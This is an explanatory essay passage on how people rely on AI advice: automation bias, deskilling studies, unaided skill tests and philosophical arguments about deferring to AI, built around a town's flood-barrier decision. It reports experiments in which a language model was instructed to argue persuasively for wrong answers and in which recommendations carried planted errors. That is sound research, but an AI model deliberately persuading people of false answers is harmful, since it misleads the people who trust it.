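Shaw and Nave changed the conditions in the other two experiments. In one, with 485 people, they gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. The timed participants got fewer problems right, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Even participants with unlimited time followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice (74.6% against 80.3%).

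The last experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and followed right advice slightly more often too. So they judged the advice better, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

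*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each before answering again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers then tested whether it could persuade people in the fifth.

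When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. So people could learn that an adviser was bad, but only if they were shown the answers. Few officials get that feedback. A town that builds to 4.2 m may wait decades to find out whether it needed the last half metre, and by then the official who recommended it will probably have retired.

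The questions in this experiment were so hard that when Jones and colleagues tried them out on 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The participants therefore had little understanding of their own to check the advice against. They are a reasonable model of someone who only relays advice, but people who know their subject might resist the advice better.

Wrong AI advice hurts doctors' performance even though they know their subject. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial on this question in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult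 ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

About 70% of the doctors in the trial consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across six cases, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. If the errors did harm only in those three cases, the loss there was about 23 points. The trial was small, but its doctors had training, other reference works and a free choice about using the system, which is roughly what a careful employer would provide.

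This tendency has an older name, automation bias, which means accepting what an automated system recommends while disregarding information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

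Experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions. Very experienced readers rated most of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion wasn't wrong, so they clearly could read them, but wrong suggestions still led many of them to give wrong ratings. One missed error therefore shows only that a person relied on the advice that time. Only a pattern of misses, or a failure to see the error when somebody points to it, suggests that they couldn't have caught it.

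Unlike those older systems, chatbots give reasons for their advice, but the reasons may not make mistakes easier to spot. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by a few percentage points, but the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. An official who has read the system's reasons for the 4.2 m may be no better able to reject a bad figure than one who saw only the number.

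### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

Both weight of advice and Schemmer's measures require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide before they saw the advice. Asking for a first answer also changes the reliance being measured. An official who has worked out 3.8 m can compare it with the system's 4.2 m, and the 0.4 m gap gives her a reason to ask what she left out. If she reads 4.2 m first, she may never form her own estimate, and then she has no disagreement to notice.

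Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. The term covers techniques that make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring them to give their own answer first. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it in their review is limited to one experiment.

Giving a first answer could also make people stubborn. Once the official has told her colleagues 3.8 m, she may defend it out of pride, and her low weight of advice will look like independent judgment. In Schemmer's terms, she would keep more of her right answers and correct fewer of her wrong ones. An examiner can guard against this by letting officials write their first answers privately and by checking how often they do each.

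At work, a busy official usually pastes the question into a chatbot and reads the reply before thinking about it. Experiments that ask people for a first answer before showing them the advice therefore probably make them look more independent than they are at work. Shaw and Nave's design is closer to working conditions because the chatbot was available from the start, but it gave them no first answers to compare.

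A council could still use the technique by asking the official to write down a rough height and one or two reasons before consulting the system, and to attach the note to the final recommendation. If the final figure differs, a council member can ask what changed the official's mind, which is a much better question than whether the official used AI. The note also shows a little of what the official can do alone, though "Dependence: what a person can do without the advice" covers proper tests of that. An official could consult the system first and write the note afterwards, so a council that wanted to check would have to watch the official write it.

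### Luck, second systems and live decisions

People can catch a planted error without understanding it. An official who rejects half of the system's advice at random will catch three planted errors out of three one time in eight. She will also reject about half of the good advice, so the comparison in the fourth step will reveal this if the test is long enough. People can also reject a wrong answer and still get the problem wrong. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, this happened on 7.1% of the occasions when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. An examiner who counted only rejections would have scored these as successes.

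The official might also have checked with a second system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

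That is good for patients, but a doctor who reconsiders because the light is red has shown only that she responds to warnings. The same is true of an official who pastes the memo into another chatbot and reports the mistake it finds. The town benefits from this kind of checking and should encourage it, but reporting the mistake is evidence of understanding only if the official can also explain, without consulting an AI system, why the statement is wrong and what difference it makes to the barrier.

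Planting errors in real decisions raises ethical problems that laboratories mostly avoid. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. Shaw and Nave also debriefed their participants. A wrong answer about a bat and a ball harms nobody before the debriefing, but a wrong barrier height could reach a council vote or a contractor's drawings before anyone corrected it. Threat image projection avoids this problem because the software reveals the false image within moments, while the bag is still at the checkpoint.

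It is safest for a council to use closed cases or exercises. If it insists on testing live advice, somebody other than the official has to keep a list of the planted errors and hold the memo in the office until those errors are removed. Officials should also agree to such tests in advance, even if they don't know when one is coming. The warning will make them more watchful, so they will do somewhat better on the test than in their usual work. Testing them secretly would avoid that, but officials who found out would have good reason to distrust the system even when it was right.

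The published numbers also may not apply well to officials. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Chatbots that are wrong half the time, like Shaw and Nave's, are much less accurate than the ones officials use. "Why better AI advisers make the difference harder to see" covers what happens when errors become rare.

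These experiments also need questions with right answers. The chance of a 3.7 m flood in 30 years can be calculated from the 1% estimate, so an examiner can plant a mistake in the system's answer. But nobody can mark the official right or wrong for agreeing with the system's advice to build the barrier before the new school.

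## Dependence: what a person can do without the advice

An official can be right about the barrier only because somebody else has the reasons. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) credits him with starting the current debate about trust in science, in 1985. Large research teams produce results that no single member could vouch for. Hardwig concluded that either the team alone knows such a result, or each member knows it partly by trusting colleagues.

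This dependence is "opaque" when a person lacks the expertise even to check the colleague's work. Koskinen argues that scientists can accept opaque dependence on a colleague, who is answerable for careless or dishonest work, but that an AI system can't take responsibility for anything. A hydrologist who invented the 3.7 m figure, for example, could lose her job.

Almost everyone is epistemically dependent on others, so it says little about how an official would cope alone. An official who took 3.7 m from a hydrologist's report years ago still depends on the hydrologist's reasons, but loses nothing if the hydrologist emigrates. Dependence in the practical sense is a difference between two scores:

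dependence = performance with the advice − performance without it

### Two officials who both score 90%

Suppose two officials each get 90% of 50 flood cases right with the system. On 50 other cases of equal difficulty, without the system, one gets 88% right and the other 60%, so their gaps are 2 and 30 points.

The first official can evidently handle this kind of case alone. She may still use the system for everything, and she may not understand floods very well, since a good rule of thumb could be enough for 50 similar cases. The 2-point gap is also only a rough estimate, because with 50 cases in each condition, chance alone could move it by about 12 points either way.

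The second official's 30-point difference is too large to put down to chance. She can't reach 90% on these cases without the system, but that doesn't mean she copies it. If the system also scores 90% by itself, she may be adding nothing. If it scores only 75%, she must be correcting some of its mistakes, because copying it would have left her at 75%. She would then be good at judging the advice, even though she can't do as well without it.

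An observer needs both scores as well as the gap between them. An official who scores 60% both with and without the system does not depend on it, but is wrong too often to be recommending flood barriers.

A person's score with AI is, by itself, weak evidence of what they can do without it. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a university course that let students use AI for programming exercises, then had an AI examiner question 247 of them about the code they submitted. How well they answered did not correlate with the quality of that code (−0.07), but did correlate with their average grade across the degree (0.42).

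### Never learned, lost or only slower

The second official's 60% has at least three possible explanations, and her employer should respond differently to each. She may never have learned to do these cases, she may have learned and then lost the skill, or she may need more time than the test allowed.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | One unaided test | She fails, and nothing in her record suggests that she could ever do it. |
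| Lost the skill | Unaided tests before she started using the system and again later | Her score falls, and the scores of colleagues who don't use the system do not. |
| Slower without the system | An unaided test with no time limit | Her score rises close to 90%. |

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines de-skilling as the decline of an existing skill because AI has taken over the practice. It describes this as fairly easy to detect, since the person does worse on assessments that used to show competence. That is true only if someone kept the earlier results. If a council first tests its official two years after buying the system, it can't tell whether the official lost the skill or never had it.

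Many tests also don't separate speed from accuracy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles, with AI help available on request in the middle phase only. In the last phase, those who had asked for help correctly solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The 11% difference could come from more mistakes or from slower work. Participants also chose whether to ask for help, so those who asked may have been weaker from the start.

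### Learning a task with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and then took a quiz without AI.

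The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives it as 17%. The AI group was not reliably faster either. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers working without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught them a lot. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

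Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
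| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The programmers also chose how to work, so curiosity may explain both why some asked more questions and why they learned more. Still, the groups that scored 39% and 86% had both let the AI write their code, so an employer who asked only whether they had done that could not have told them apart. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score.

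In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people who had used a chatbot did worse without it than people who had never had it, even on a skill learned at school. In their first experiment, participants solved fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a chatbot for the first 12, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, that group got 57% right, compared with 74% for the group that never had the chatbot.

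Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That minimum was easy to reach with a chatbot, so weak solvers were more likely to stay in the chatbot group. In a second experiment, with 585 participants, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

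The loss was concentrated among participants who said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, but the groups had done about equally well on the opening test.

Liu and colleagues think the chatbot made participants less willing to persist, since people don't forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Those who had used it for answers did skip more of the final problems (13%, against 7% in the group without it). Skipping didn't reduce their pay, which didn't depend on right answers. An examiner testing an official should therefore count blank answers separately from wrong ones, because a blank may only mean that the official gave up.

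When money depended on the result, people who had used AI did no worse without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina reply to an email from an imaginary boss, explaining what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Participants could earn up to about $18 for good work. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less-educated participants and 0.83 among the rest.

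Then, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case. The less-educated participants who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better than similar people who hadn't, so they kept a small part of their gain. Among the more educated, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

This follow-up concerned the same business, so it tested whether people had absorbed the case, not whether they could solve a new one. But a council member wants to know something similar about an official who has just presented a recommendation. Participants who used the assistant heavily wrote good answers whether or not they worked hard on the task, but only those who worked hard scored substantially higher on the follow-up.

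Designers can encourage the more useful habits. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards than students without it. A version that guided students through the work largely removed this harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received feedback that discouraged them from simply taking answers later did about as well alone as people who had practised without AI. Neither design made people better than those who had practised without AI, so an employer who wants officials to improve will probably need to train them as well.

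### The endoscopy study

None of these experiments could show whether experienced people lose a skill they have had for decades. The best-known evidence on that is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

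Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI makes clinicians lose skill and found only this study.

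The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no data on it.

Workload is a more serious problem. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors who were more tired or had less time might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

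*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which it finds hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay level (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

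A further doubt arises because the detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without AI in the first. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, by about 8 points in one pooled analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. So perhaps something about the second period, such as the workload or the patients, lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour another explanation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them did worse than usual without AI.

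On either reading of the study, the doctors' unaided performance fell by 6.0 points over time, but their dependence in the second period, the gap between days with and without AI, was only 2.9 points. A hospital that measured only this gap would have missed about half of the decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

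| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change from the first phase to the last in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterward.

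The trial was too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were, on average, 17 months further into the study by the last phase. They might have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden a loss.

The two studies also differed in timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might fade once the doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors had probably got used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit that is easier to reverse than a lost skill. An official could also do worse the day after using an advisory system than after a month without it, so an examiner should record when the official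 last used it.

AI may even help beginners in this field. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with such software to better colonoscopies later, but it relied on past records from only six endoscopists.

### What an unaided test for an official would look like

Airline pilots already take unaided tests. The autopilot does most of the flying on a normal flight, but pilots must regularly show an examiner in a simulator that they can fly by hand, including after an engine fails. In their reply to letters about the endoscopy study, Budzyń and two colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals do something similar by measuring performance separately with and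 without AI and scheduling practice with the system off.

A test for the water official could work as follows:

1. The examiner picks tasks that the official might really have to do alone, such as reading the river gauges at night and deciding when to close the floodgates.
2. The examiner collects cases with agreed answers, as for a planted-error test, and divides them at random into two sets.
3. The official does one set with the advisory system and the other without it, keeping the calculator, the printed manual and the river records for both.
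4. When time runs out, the examiner notes the score and lets the official finish, then marks the work again.
5. The examiner repeats the test every year with new cases. Ideally, the first test takes place before the system arrives.

The third step matters because officials never worked from memory alone. An examiner who took away the manual along with the AI would overestimate the official's dependence on the AI.

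Someone also has to supervise the test, because people may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. These were online workers with little at stake, and an official whose job might depend on the score would be more tempted.

Even a careful test will detect only heavy dependence. With 20 cases in each set, a difference as large as 90% versus 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. A council member with ten minutes for questions can't run such a test, but can ask the official's employer whether anyone has and what the scores were.

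### A situation that may never arise

The main objection to testing people without the advice is that they may never have to work without it. We don't judge an accountant by her long division, because she has a calculator. If the system is always available, the town gets the official's 90%, and the unaided 60% has little practical importance.

Van de Sande and colleagues favour testing, but they develop a version of this objection. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. On this view, a low unaided score may reflect a sensible use of the official's time.

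They also give the reply, which is that people still need enough skill for the times when the system is absent, working badly or misleading. A water official could well lose access to the system, because the storm that raises the river can also bring down power and phone lines. Even if the system is available 99.9% of the time over the year, it is most likely to fail on the night when somebody has to decide about the floodgates.

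When a system is misleading but still running, the official has to notice that something is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors. But spotting a mistake in someone else's answer can take less skill than producing an answer, so an official who scores 60% alone might be quite good at it. Planting errors in the advice tests this ability more directly than an unaided test does.

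How strong the reply is therefore depends on the task. The duty officer should be able to read the gauges and close the gates without any system, and a 30-point gap there is dangerous. Fitting the curve behind the 3.7 m estimate is less urgent, because a barrier takes years to plan and build, so the council can wait a week for the system to come back. If the official's gap is on that task, the town could reasonably pay for a backup system or keep a hydrologist's phone number instead of giving the official more training.

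## Whether a decision-maker needs to understand

If a town can call a hydrologist, it may not be clear why it should train its water official to understand floods. A flood barrier holds back the same amount of water whether or not the official who recommended it can explain its height. If only the barrier's performance matters, a council member who spends ten minutes of a meeting testing the official's understanding is wasting time.

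### The case for doing without

Ministers have always decided things they don't fully understand. A health minister may have to settle a vaccine contract, a hospital merger and nurses' pay in the same week, and hardly anyone understands all three. The minister relies on staff who understand each one, and few voters object. If only people who understood a matter could decide it, specialists would run the government, and they would understand just as little outside their own fields.

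Relying on an adviser makes even more sense when the adviser is right more often than the decision-maker. Suppose a system gets 95% of yes-or-no questions about flood defences right and an official gets 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 23, with the system right on 19 and the official right on 4. An official who can't tell which 4 those are should side with the system every time.

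Even an official with good judgment may do worse by using it than by copying the advice. Official B, from the section on reliance, chose correctly in three quarters of her disagreements with the advice, whether her own answer or the system's was right. With this more accurate system, she would keep her own answer on 3 of the 4 questions where only she was right, but also on about 5 of the 19 where only the system was right. She would finish with about 93 right answers, two fewer than if she had copied the system.

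The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a general principle of this kind, called epistemic deference. He argues that if a future superintelligence is more likely than we are to be right on most topics, we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. People harmed by officials' past misjudgments would have good reason to agree. It seems odd to ask residents to accept two more wrong decisions in every hundred so that their official can think for herself.

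Some philosophers would deny that the official lacks understanding. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. They hold that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. An advisory system might likewise be part of an official's understanding. Together, the official and the system can explain the 4.2 m, apply the reasons to a new case and spot mistakes, so a council that takes away the laptop would be testing only part of the mind that made the recommendation.

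Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, imagine a blind woman, Saira, whose earpiece names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer notices the voice and is just aware of a door ahead, as a skilled carpenter stops noticing the hammer. Philosophers call a tool "transparent" when its user stops noticing it, and several think only transparent tools can become part of a mind.

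This doesn't help the water official much, because she consulted the system the day before the meeting and read its answer as text. An official who has worked with the same system for years and has it open in front of her has a better claim. But a council that questioned the two together would learn only that the pair understands the barrier, not what the official adds. It could learn nearly as much by typing its questions into the system.

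### Mistakes that nobody else will catch

Naeem and Hauser are replying to the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who worries that if an AI system becomes part of someone's mind, its errors become that person's errors. A user who has stopped noticing the tool is unlikely to check it.

The most practical argument for understanding assumes that the system will sometimes be wrong about something important, that nobody else will correct the error before the town acts, and that an official who understands floods is more likely to notice it than one who doesn't.

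The assumption that a decision-maker who understands will notice bad advice may be wrong, since wrong suggestions misled even many of the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The example of Official B also shows that a person can lose more by rejecting good advice than she gains by catching errors. A town might do better to pay for a second system to check the first.

However, they misled the inexperienced radiologists far more often. An official who suspects a mistake can also ask an engineer to look at it instead of overruling the system. Official B would then raise about 8 queries in 100 questions, and 3 of them would uncover a real mistake. If the engineer settled every query correctly, the town would get 98 right answers instead of 95. The other 5 queries would only take some of the engineer's time.

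A second system could also raise queries, but it may have the same weakness as the first. The philosopher Dina Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. She has only the output of a classifier, a program that sorts photographs into dogs and wolves with a high success rate. She doesn't know that the classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the background, which it learned to do because every wolf in the pictures used to build it was standing in snow. Its success rate holds for similar pictures but is little guide to how it will classify a dog photographed in snow.

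The system's 95% figure also comes from past cases. If a new housing estate makes rain reach the river faster than it did in the records, the system may do much worse, and a second system that learned from the same records will probably make the same mistake. An official who knows that the 3.7 m estimate is based on those records has a reason to distrust both systems. Understanding is most useful when conditions have changed, and may add little in routine cases like those the town has already tested.

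### Missing and conflicting advice

Another argument is that officials will sometimes have to decide without advice, or with conflicting advice from two systems, and that someone who has only ever relayed advice will decide badly.

A town can prepare for some of these situations without requiring the decision-maker to understand the AI's advice. In case a storm cuts off the AI system, the town can print a rule that any careful person can follow, giving the gauge reading at which to close the floodgates.

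Conflicting advice is harder to prepare for. Suppose residents downstream hire a consultant whose system recommends 4.8 m instead of 4.2 m. The official could average the two and propose 4.5 m. This has some merit, because when estimates err independently, their average tends to be more accurate than a typical single estimate. She could also ask a third system and go with the majority.

Both methods assume that the systems were answering the same question. If the 4.8 m figure allows for the upstream estate doubling in size and the 4.2 m figure doesn't, 4.5 m suits neither case, and the council should ask whether the estate will grow. An official who understands the two memos can spot this difference by comparing them. One who doesn't could ask her own system to explain it and would probably get a good answer, but she couldn't judge whether the explanation was fair to the other side. The residents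 downstream would also have little reason to accept a ruling from the adviser they are disputing.

### An adviser that steers

An adviser can also steer a person towards a choice without saying anything false, by leaving things out. For example, a company that builds concrete barriers might supply the town's system, and the system might never mention the option of a reservoir upstream. The argument for understanding is that the council needs somebody who will notice what is missing, and an official who knows the subject is more likely to do so.

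Steering doesn't require a bad motive. Koskinen cites the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's point that researchers must trust their colleagues to make acceptable value decisions, since research always involves trading some risks against others. The 0.5 m margin is partly a value decision, because it depends on how much the town will pay to guard against a mistake in the estimate. If the official takes the 0.5 m for a fact of hydrology, the system has in effect set the town's level of caution without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

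A sceptic could reply that understanding the advice does little to protect a decision-maker from being steered. A skilful adviser can adapt its arguments to an expert, and experts who are confident in their own judgment may not look for outside influence. An official also sees only a few memos, whereas independent testers could put thousands of questions to the system and discover that it favours concrete, which no single memo would reveal.

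The sceptic is largely right about this, and a town should want such tests. But testers can say only that the system tends to favour concrete, not what it left out of Tuesday's memo. To notice what was left out, the official needs to know the main ways of protecting a town from floods and which of the memo's figures are choices. She could learn both without deep expertise, such as being able to fit a curve to river records.

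### Reasons of one's own

The remaining argument is that officials owe the people affected by a decision their actual reasons for making it. An official who doesn't understand the recommendation has only one such reason, which is that the system made it.

Someone might object that residents are entitled to good reasons, no matter who thought of them. Judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and the town can publish the system's memo. "The system is right 95% of the time" is also a respectable reason, and the official can honestly call it her own.

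Linda Zagzebski calls reasons like this content-independent, though, because they would support whatever the authority had recommended. If the system had proposed 5.2 m, the official could have defended that in the same words. She therefore can't use her reason to answer a resident who asks why the barrier shouldn't be 4.0 m. The published memo may help, but only if it happens to cover that question.

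Babushkina holds that a decision-maker is responsible for the decision as well as the action that follows, because until somebody acts, she can still weigh the alternatives and change her mind. Babushkina concludes that anyone who decides responsibly with AI has a duty to evaluate the reasons for acting. An official who can't tell whether a resident's objection is a good one can't do this, so the objections she hears at a public hearing can't properly affect her recommendation.

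This argument applies more to some parts of the decision than to others. Residents can reasonably expect the official to have reasons for choosing to fund a barrier before funding a school, but few want her personal reasons for choosing one curve-fitting method over another.

### The comparison with human staff

These arguments seem to count against a minister who relies on civil servants as well as an official who relies on an AI system. If everyone accepts the minister's reliance, it seems unfair to be stricter with the official. How fair the stricter standard is depends on what a minister gets from human staff that an AI system can't provide.

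For Koskinen, the advantage of human colleagues is that they answer for their work. She draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A climber relies on a rope, for example, and isn't betrayed if it snaps. A hydrologist who knows that the minister may call her back next year has a reason to mention her doubts and keep notes that others can check. That gives some reassurance to a minister who can't follow the hydrology.

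This advantage is real but easy to exaggerate. Fear of blame also leads staff to hide mistakes, and a well-tested system may be more accurate than a nervous hydrologist. The town can hold the system's supplier to account if the contract allows it, though the supplier probably won't vouch for a particular barrier height. If the 4.2 m figure turns out to be wrong, somebody still has to explain it. When the adviser can't, the official has to, and needs to understand the figure to explain it properly.

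Another difference is that many officials may consult the same system. Imagine 50 towns that each need a barrier, and advisers who have a 5% chance of recommending one that is too low:

| | 50 separate hydrologists | One system with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns with a low barrier | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that every town gets it right | 8% | 95% |
| Chance that every town gets it wrong | Practically zero | 5% |

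The shared system is no worse on average, and it is much more likely to leave every town safe. But when it fails, it fails in every town at once, and the towns are less likely to find out in time. If one hydrologist makes a mistake, an official in the next town may wonder why her neighbour's barrier is so much lower, but if all 50 towns have the same flaw, comparing barriers will only reassure them. Real systems fall somewhere between the two columns, since each official supplies different documents and asks different questions. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, warns that an AI system's errors can repeat across many conversations and be harder to correct than one person's.

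The same document describes Anthropic's fear that AI could remove a check on illegitimate seizures of power. People attempting to seize power this way have always needed many others to cooperate, including officials willing to carry out their policies, and enough refusals could stop them. AI could do the work those people used to do, so Anthropic wants Claude itself to refuse such requests. Officials who only relay advice would weaken the check even if they all kept their jobs, because an official who doesn't understand what she is approving is unlikely to realise that she should refuse.

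The most important difference is that a chain of AI advice may contain no human who understands the matter. A minister who can't answer a question can pass it to a civil servant, who can pass it to a hydrologist who knows the answer. Suppose instead that the minister asks the civil servant, the civil servant asks an assistant, and the assistant asks a chatbot. The answer looks carefully checked because three people have handled it, but none of them could have found a mistake in it.

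According to Koskinen, scientists deal with a similar problem by accepting results from instruments they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands how the instrument works and takes responsibility for it. She argues that many AI systems break this arrangement because their calculations are too fast and complex for any human to follow fully. One proposed remedy is to treat the person and the system as a single "extended agent", with the person answering for both. Koskinen doubts that this fits the way scientists trust one another, since the person would be vouching for a system they still couldn't fully follow.

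The council's position is somewhat easier than the scientists'. It needs someone who understands why 4.2 m is a suitable height, but nobody has to understand how the system produced that figure. A hydrologist can meet this need by checking the reasoning against the river records, without knowing anything about language models. The comparison with ministers therefore supports officials who rely on AI only if, like a good minister, they can consult someone who understands the answer and will vouch for it.

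### Positions in between

Several positions lie between requiring full understanding and requiring none. One, the principle of epistemic heed, responds to a worry raised by the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman. They argue that people need practice to judge well, so a judge who relies more and more on guidelines for sentencing will gradually get worse at judging. Following Aristotle, they also think that using one's judgment is part of living well. Bostrom's deference would avoid more mistakes but leave people with little practice at judging.

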